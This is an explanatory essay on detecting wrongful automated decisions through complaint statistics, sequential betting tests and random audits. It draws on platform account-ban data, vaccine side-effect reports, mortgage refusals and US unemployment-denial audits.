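But the jump would have been easy to miss. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that Meta said in July it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. Even if all of them had been in the EU, they would have equalled less than 0.4% of the account records Meta filed there in the following six months. An analyst would have had to look at child-safety bans separately, but Meta often uses its own labels instead of the standard ones. A rise in those bans would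 not show whether Meta had caught more abusers or accused more innocent people.

Users and the press therefore noticed the problem sooner than anyone was likely to from the register. For the register to reveal such a problem as quickly, it would need to show complaints and reversals by week and type of violation. A surge in reversed child-safety bans could then have stood out, if Meta's reviewers recognised the mistakes. Many users said their appeals were ignored, so reversals might have stayed low while wrongful bans continued.

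Appeals Centre Europe, an outside dispute body, began taking cases about account suspensions in June 2025, but it doesn't handle those about child sexual abuse material. People who lost their accounts after being accused of child abuse offences, an especially damaging accusation, therefore had one fewer place to contest it.

User groups can record details that the database omits, such as several bans against one person or an unsuccessful appeal. Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, documented more than 700 reports in Europe in 2026, over 360 of them from EU countries. These reports come from people who knew where to send them, so they can't measure the total number of cases. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 similar complaints in 2025, most often about restrictions without a proper explanation, and opened 26 proceedings, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram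 можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026).

Despite detection, wrongful bans were continuing in July 2026, and appeals often led only to more AI, according to Constantin's *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026). In June, the Oversight Board, a panel Meta created to review its moderation, upheld a ban on someone who had threatened a journalist but raised concerns about due process in account bans generally (*Multiple Case Decision*, 2026). Users told the board that their appeals also seemed to be automated, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

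### Account bans at an AI company

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes worldwide totals of account bans and appeals. The latest totals are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earliest in the table are in its *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 are as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign by users.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Reversal rate |
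|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The company may have banned a larger share of honest users, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. If people who appealed were at least as likely to have been wrongly banned as those who didn't, and reviewers decided appeals correctly, between 42,000 and 1.2 million of the 2026 bans were wrongful.

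The totals don't separate the reasons for the bans. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaches of its terms and for sign-ups from unsupported locations. A spammer with a thousand accounts could add a thousand times as many bans to the total as a researcher whose questions looked dangerous. The totals also omit how many bans software issued alone, how long appeals took and how many were still open. Anthropic lets people banned from its consumer plans for policy violations log in to export their data, so they avoid one of the losses that Instagram users described to the Oversight Board.

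### Cost, over-removal and abuse of appeals

Platforms can't examine 148 million decisions a week by hand, but reviewing complaints is more manageable. If Meta's staff spent five minutes on each of its 15.3 million complaints, the work would occupy about 1,400 people full-time. Meta had roughly 5,900 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from about 7,700, according to Drecksler (2026). Human review of every complaint would therefore be expensive but possible, and Meta could begin with accounts that people had used for years.

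The cost of taking disputes to an outside body is more contentious, because the platform usually pays and users pay little or nothing. People who have lost an account can therefore afford to use these bodies, but a body that earns money from disputes has a reason to attract more of them, and it might favour users to do so. Appeals Centre Europe's record on suspended accounts is some evidence against this, since it sided with the platform in about two-thirds of the cases it could review. A study for the Commission covers the bodies' costs and how they admit complaints, according to *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement* (Tar, 2026).

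Critics also worry that the Act encourages platforms to remove too much. Szczepanski (2026), in *DSA : Strengthening Platform Moderation*, argues that the Act has made automatic moderation stricter. A platform that fears a fine could write broader terms and remove content in doubtful cases, and the database would record those removals as violations of the platform's own rules. But the dispute centre also found many cases where platforms removed too little. Of the decisions it reviewed, it disagreed with 63% of those that left reported content up and 52% of removals. Organisations that campaign against hate speech sent in many of the reported posts and probably chose clear violations, so neither figure gives the platforms' general error rate. A platform that simply removed less would wrongly leave more content up.

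Some people abuse the complaint system, and the Act lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from users who repeatedly file obviously baseless ones. The largest platforms did this about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025. YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of these suspensions, more than one for every five complaints it decided. Its low reversal rate may mean that it receives many frivolous complaints, or that it rejects good ones too readily. If it rejects good ones too readily, it would be barring people with genuine complaints, much as Equifax's rule on repeat disputes could.

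## Detecting a faulty system from complaints and random checks

The EU's register shows how many decisions were made, but not which of them were wrong. While a system is still running, an institution can look for wrongful decisions by testing whether some group of people complains more than its size would suggest. This takes little work but depends on who complains. The institution can also investigate a random sample of decisions, which works even if nobody complains but takes more work.

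### Turning complaints into evidence

One complaint seldom shows whether a person was unlucky or the system is faulty. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a test that combines complaints as they arrive. People who think a system has harmed them report to a database. Its administrator knows each group's share of everyone the system affects, but knows nothing about the people who don't report. A group can be any set of people the records identify, such as women over 60 or everyone whose case went through a new version of the software.

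The null hypothesis, which is the assumption the test tries to reject, is that the group is not overrepresented by more than a chosen factor β:

group's share of complaints ≤ β × group's share of affected people

With β = 1, any overrepresentation counts. With β = 2, the group's share of complaints has to be more than double its share of affected people.

To conclude anything about harm, the administrator also needs an assumption about who complains. Suppose the group makes at most b times as many complaints per harmed person as the population does on average. Rejecting the null hypothesis then implies that the group suffers harm at least β/b times as often as average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, that is at least 1.4 times. The administrator can't work out b from the complaints alone and has to estimate it from other evidence or guess.

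Dai and colleagues give two algorithms. One counts the group's complaints and raises an alarm when the count exceeds what the null hypothesis allows by more than a margin for chance. The other treats each complaint as a bet against the null hypothesis and tracks the winnings.

### A worked example

Suppose people with two jobs make up 20% of those affected by a benefit agency's decisions but 40% of those who complain. A score starts at 1, doubles with each complaint from this group, and is multiplied by 0.75 with every other complaint. If the score reaches 20, it triggers an alarm.

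The multipliers are likelihood ratios. A complaint from the group is twice as likely if its true share of complaints is 40% rather than 20% (0.40 / 0.20), and any other complaint is 0.75 times as likely (0.60 / 0.80). If the share really is 40%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 0.75 ≈ 0.105 per complaint

An alarm is raised when the score reaches 20, so the score's logarithm must grow by ln 20, or about 3.0. At the average rate, this takes about 29 complaints, though chance can make it happen earlier or later. If 12 of the first 29 complaints come from the group, the score is 2¹² × 0.75¹⁷, or about 31, which is enough for an alarm.

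If nothing is wrong and the group makes 20% of complaints, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

so the score has no tendency to rise. Imagine 1,000 fault-free systems, each with a score of 1, and suppose staff stop updating any score that reaches 20. The scores add up to 1,000 at the start and, on average, still do however long the monitoring continues. If more than 50 of them reached 20 on average, those alone would add up to more than 1,000, and there are no negative scores to offset them. At most 5% of fault-free systems can therefore ever raise an alarm. Mathematicians call this result Ville's inequality. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses it to monitor predictive models for an unlimited time.

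The word "ever" matters because an ordinary statistical test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if staff run it once. If they rerun it every week, each run adds another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared the two approaches on streams of quality scores for AI systems in which nothing had changed. A conventional rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another, while a test built like this score did so on about 3%.

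The multipliers 2 and 0.75 are the best choice only if the true share is 40%. At 30%, they would need about 460 complaints, while multipliers of 1.5 and 0.875 would need about 106. The framework therefore adjusts the multipliers as complaints arrive. For a group that makes up a share p of affected people, a complaint from the group multiplies the score by 1 + λ(1 − βp), and any other complaint multiplies it by 1 − λβp, where λ is the size of the bet. The example uses a fixed λ of 1.25, but Dai and colleagues let λ vary between 0 and 1. The guarantee still holds because the algorithm sets each bet using only earlier complaints.

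Watching many groups makes a false alarm more likely. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the administrator multiplies the threshold by the number of groups. With 29 groups, the threshold rises from 20 to 580, but the average wait only about doubles, to 61 complaints, because the score grows by multiplication.

### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports to VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. COVID-19 vaccines caused some cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. Doctors first noticed individual cases, and later studies confirmed which group was at risk. The researchers replayed the 2021 myocarditis reports in order, tracking 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a 10% limit on false alarms.

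With β = 2, the betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. The strictest version of the counting test needed 69 reports for the men and 530 for the boys. A looser version needed only 34 for the men, but its guarantee is approximate and least reliable when there are few reports. The researchers had already selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, so the test only identified who was at risk of an illness that others had found.

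A second trial used 2019 data on about 183,000 refused mortgage applicants at three large American lenders. Dai and colleagues defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated them. If everyone who was refused complained, the betting test with β = 1.2 raised its first alarm after 519 complaints on average. The groups it flagged had suffered this harm 1.65 times as often as average. With β = 1.8, the average number of complaints before the first alarm rose to almost 10,000, so the researchers advise starting with a low β and raising it later.

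They also simulated an unfavourable pattern in which the applicants in the worst financial shape complained most. With β = 1.6, the looser counting test picked groups whose risk was on average only 5% above normal, compared with 71% for the betting test. Even so, a healthy debt ratio doesn't entitle anyone to a loan, so an alarm of this kind is a reason to examine the lender's files before drawing conclusions.

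The method also takes longer to detect a problem in a small group. Northern Irish families made up about 3.5% of the UK's child benefit suspensions based on travel data, and about 5.3% of the wrongful ones. If all wrongly suspended families had been equally likely to complain, and nobody else had complained, the score would have needed about 730 complaints to single out Northern Ireland, even with the best multipliers.

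### When complaints mislead

The test compares groups, so it misses a fault that affects everyone equally. If a coding error makes one decision in ten wrongful in every group, complaints may multiply while each group's share of them stays the same, and the score won't change. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit-risk models that has this property by design. It examines which borrowers default, given the number of defaults that month, so a general rise in defaults does not trigger it.

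One solution is to run the old and new versions of a system side by side and treat everyone handled by the new version as a group. If the new version makes 20% of the decisions and accounts for 40% of the complaints, the worked example applies directly, provided that cases are assigned to the two versions at random.

Another method is to compare complaints with their past level. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, using 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about the chatbot. Posts about using it for therapy began to increase after OpenAI released a new model in May 2024. The researchers' monitor, run later on the old posts, would have raised an alert by 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. But the researchers chose to track therapy in hindsight. The monitor also sorted posts into topics learned from earlier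 posts. When it used the topics from early 2023, it never raised an alert. An agency that files complaints under a vague heading such as "other" could miss a rise in the same way.

Neither solution helps when people never learn of the decision. A borrower who paid more because of Equifax's faulty scores would not have known to complain.

The assumption about who complains is the method's weakest point. In the worked example, if people with two jobs were about 2.7 times as likely to complain as everyone else, they would make up 40% of complainants even if they suffered no extra harm. The score would then almost certainly reach 20, because the 5% limit applies only to results caused by chance. A group that suffered twice the harm but was half as willing to complain would not stand out.

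Even people with the same job can differ this much in how often they complain. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments from doctors in an American hospital system about software that drafts notes of appointments. Across 50,123 appointments, only 55 of 470 doctors left written comments, and one doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments. Problems with sleep medicine looked like one of the software's main weaknesses, apparently because a single sleep specialist commented so often. Counting each doctor once would reduce this distortion, but it wouldn't show what the 415 doctors who left no comments thought.

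Organised complaints can mislead the test too. Five fake complaints in a row from the group would raise the score from 1 to 32 and set off the alarm. Someone who wanted to hide a real problem could send fake complaints in the names of people outside the group. Three of these would more than cancel one complaint from the group. Screening for identical wording might catch some of the form letters sent to credit bureaus, but it won't be enough, because language models can write thousands of differently worded complaints. Accepting only one complaint per decision, and requiring the decision's reference number, would stop most invented complaints. It would not stop real recipients from organising, but they may have organised because the decisions were wrong.

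### Random audits

A random audit avoids these problems because staff choose the cases. If they fully investigate n randomly chosen decisions, then

chance of finding at least one wrongful decision = 1 − (1 − wrongful share)ⁿ

If 5% of decisions are wrongful, an audit of 59 randomly chosen cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongful decision. If 1% are wrongful, the audit needs 299 cases for the same chance. These numbers are almost the same whether the system has made ten thousand decisions or ten million.

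Measuring the wrongful share requires a different number of cases than finding a single error does. The last column below uses the usual approximation for a 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n), where w is the wrongful share and n is the number of cases checked.

| True wrongful share | Cases for a 95% chance of finding one | Cases to measure the share to within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 73 |
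| 10% | 29 | 139 |
| 20% | 14 | 246 |
| 50% | 5 | 385 |

The worst systems are therefore the easiest to detect. In HMRC's first rollout, 59% of suspensions were wrongful, so a full investigation of five would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one wrongful suspension. But every large system makes some errors, so a single wrongful decision doesn't prove that a rule is faulty. The evidence is stronger when several errors have the same cause, or when the wrongful share is clearly higher than under the old process. Finding no errors is also only weak evidence that a system works well. If 3% of decisions are wrongful, a sample of 59 cases will contain none about one time in six.

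Random audits are poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in a thousand, staff would need to investigate about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Complaints may reveal such a fault sooner if the people it affects have something in common.

### What American audits of benefit denials find

American states use random checks to audit denials of unemployment benefits. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, each state draws a random sample every week and investigates at least 150 denials of each of three types a year. The types are denials based on insufficient past earnings, the reason a job ended, and continuing conditions such as looking for work. Investigators check the agency's records, question the claimant, and contact employers and anyone else with relevant information, such as a doctor or a union.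 They examine only the issue on which the agency based the denial.

These investigations found that between 9% and 19% of all denials over ten years were improper, according to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers. In 2023, about 11% of denials based on past earnings were improper nationally, compared with 26% in California and 35% in Georgia.

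Small samples can also help locate a fault. California's result came from 134 cases. The agency had recalculated the claimant's earnings in 39 of them, and most of those denials were improper. Among the other 95, the rate of improper denials was under 2%. With the audit's weights applied, recalculated cases made up 28% of these denials but 95% of the improper ones. The recalculation may not have caused the errors, since staff may recalculate when the records are already doubtful, but investigators could still start with the recalculated cases.

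The estimates for a single state are rough. In the U.S. Department of Labor's example report for a fictional state, 128 cases give an improper rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 points. The audits are also slow. At 150 cases a year, a state takes about 20 weeks to investigate 59 denials of one type. That is fast enough to catch a fault like Michigan's, which lasted almost two years, but too slow to catch one like HMRC's unless a very high share of denials are wrongful. An agency launching a new system could take a year's sample in the first month.

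A full investigation is expensive for a single case, but checking a whole system this way is cheap because it requires only a sample of cases. If each investigation takes ten hours at $50 an hour, 59 cases cost about $30,000 and 385 cost about $190,000. By comparison, Michigan refunded $20.8 million after its review. Having reviewers read only the existing file would cost less but defeat the purpose, because they would see the same incomplete information that produced the decision.

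### Why audits must include people who did not respond

Suppose 40% of people answer an agency's letter, and 5% of the decisions about them are wrongful, compared with 30% for people who don't answer. The overall wrongful share is 20%, but an audit limited to people who answered would report 5%. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings both treated silence as a reason to decide against someone, so an audit that left out people who didn't answer would have missed many of the worst errors. The Ombudsman who examined Robodebt in 2017 recommended a sample that included them.

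People may also ignore the auditor. In the 2023 American audits, investigators did not interview 43% to 57% of denied claimants, depending on the type of denial. Some had gone back to work or moved. The states still completed about 97% of the cases using information from agency records, employers and other sources.

Dropping the people who did not respond could easily have distorted the results. In the parallel audit of benefits that states had paid, investigators found errors in 14% of cases where the claimant responded and 25% where the claimant did not. Those figures cover only payments, so they don't show whether people who don't respond are wrongly denied more often. Failing to answer the questionnaire can also affect eligibility, which may account for some of the gap. Auditors of adverse decisions should not count silence as proof that a decision was right, since that would repeat the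 fault the audit is meant to find.

### Who collects the reports and who must act

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that a reporting system needs three things: reports from individuals, a way of combining them, and action based on the result. They contrast VAERS, where officials look for unusually frequent vaccine side effects, with the CFPB's database of consumer complaints. The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the database, but Dai and colleagues know of none that has led to enforcement or legislation. The agency may also use complaints in less visible ways, but the design favours settling one case at a time.

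The same paper considers who should run such a system. The organisation responsible for the decisions has the best data and can fix the fault, but it can also ignore or hide the results. A customer of a software supplier, such as a hospital, can change how it uses the software and put pressure on the supplier. An outside body can go to the press or the courts, but it may lack both data and steady funding. Mozilla, a nonprofit, collected evidence from volunteers about YouTube's recommendations, but YouTube never disclosed whether it changed anything as a result. FairFare, which gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, has had more success and has influenced legislation.

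For benefits or banking, it would make sense for an outside body to run the complaints test and publish any alarm, and for a named official to be required to investigate within a fixed time. The law would have to make the institution supply each group's share of the decisions, because the outside body can't run the test without those figures. Financial regulation already contains part of this idea. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that EU rules on digital resilience make financial firms combine related technology incidents that share a root cause, while California's AI safety law, SB 53, considers each incident separately.

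The American audits show why the duty to act matters. They have measured improper denials for years, and the federal government has authorised them until August 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. States correct the improper denials found in the sample where the law allows, but the national rates of improper denial for the three types have mostly stayed between 10% and 15% since 2011. For each wrongful denial that auditors find and correct, there are many more outside the sample, and those people get nothing unless the state looks for them.

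### Automatic stopping rules

A stopping rule would automatically pause adverse decisions when a score reached its threshold, so no official would have to be persuaded first. This would shorten the detection delay, but an automatic response to a false alarm can also do damage.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor that tracked a forecasting system's errors and, at each alarm, triggered adjustments meant to help the system adapt faster. The monitor had a nominal 5% limit on false alarms. On five real data streams, including weather and electricity use, it raised alarms in all 135 runs on unaltered data, when the guarantee would have allowed about seven. On artificial data that met the guarantee's assumptions, it raised an alarm in at most one run in 60. Some of the alarms on real data may have reflected real changes, but the full system also raised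 alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no change to detect. In a test on artificial data with real changes, the system adapted more slowly with the monitor than without it. In one weather episode, repeated alarms drove the error to 12 times what it would have been without the monitor.

The guarantee could fail in a similar way because complaints aren't independent. A newspaper article about one group may prompt fifty of its members to complain in a day. News coverage of the alarm itself could also prompt more complaints, which would seem to confirm the alarm.

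The first response should therefore do little harm if the alarm is false. A score of 20 could trigger an immediate check of 59 files and a lower rate limit, and the system would be paused completely only at 1,000. If the assumptions hold, a fault-free system has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 1,000. In the worked example, pausing at 1,000 instead of 20 would delay the pause from about 29 complaints to about 66.

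A stopping rule based on random audits would be more reliable, because random selection prevents publicity and organised campaigns from affecting which cases count. Suppose an agency decides in advance to tolerate 5% of decisions being wrongful. It starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 4 for each wrongful decision the auditors find and by 0.842 for each correct one, and pauses the system if the score reaches 20. If exactly 5% of decisions are wrongful, the average multiplier is 1, so the chance of ever pausing the system unnecessarily is again at most 5%. If the score grows at its average rate, the pause would come after about 22 audited cases when 20% of decisions are wrongful, and after four or five at HMRC's 59%.
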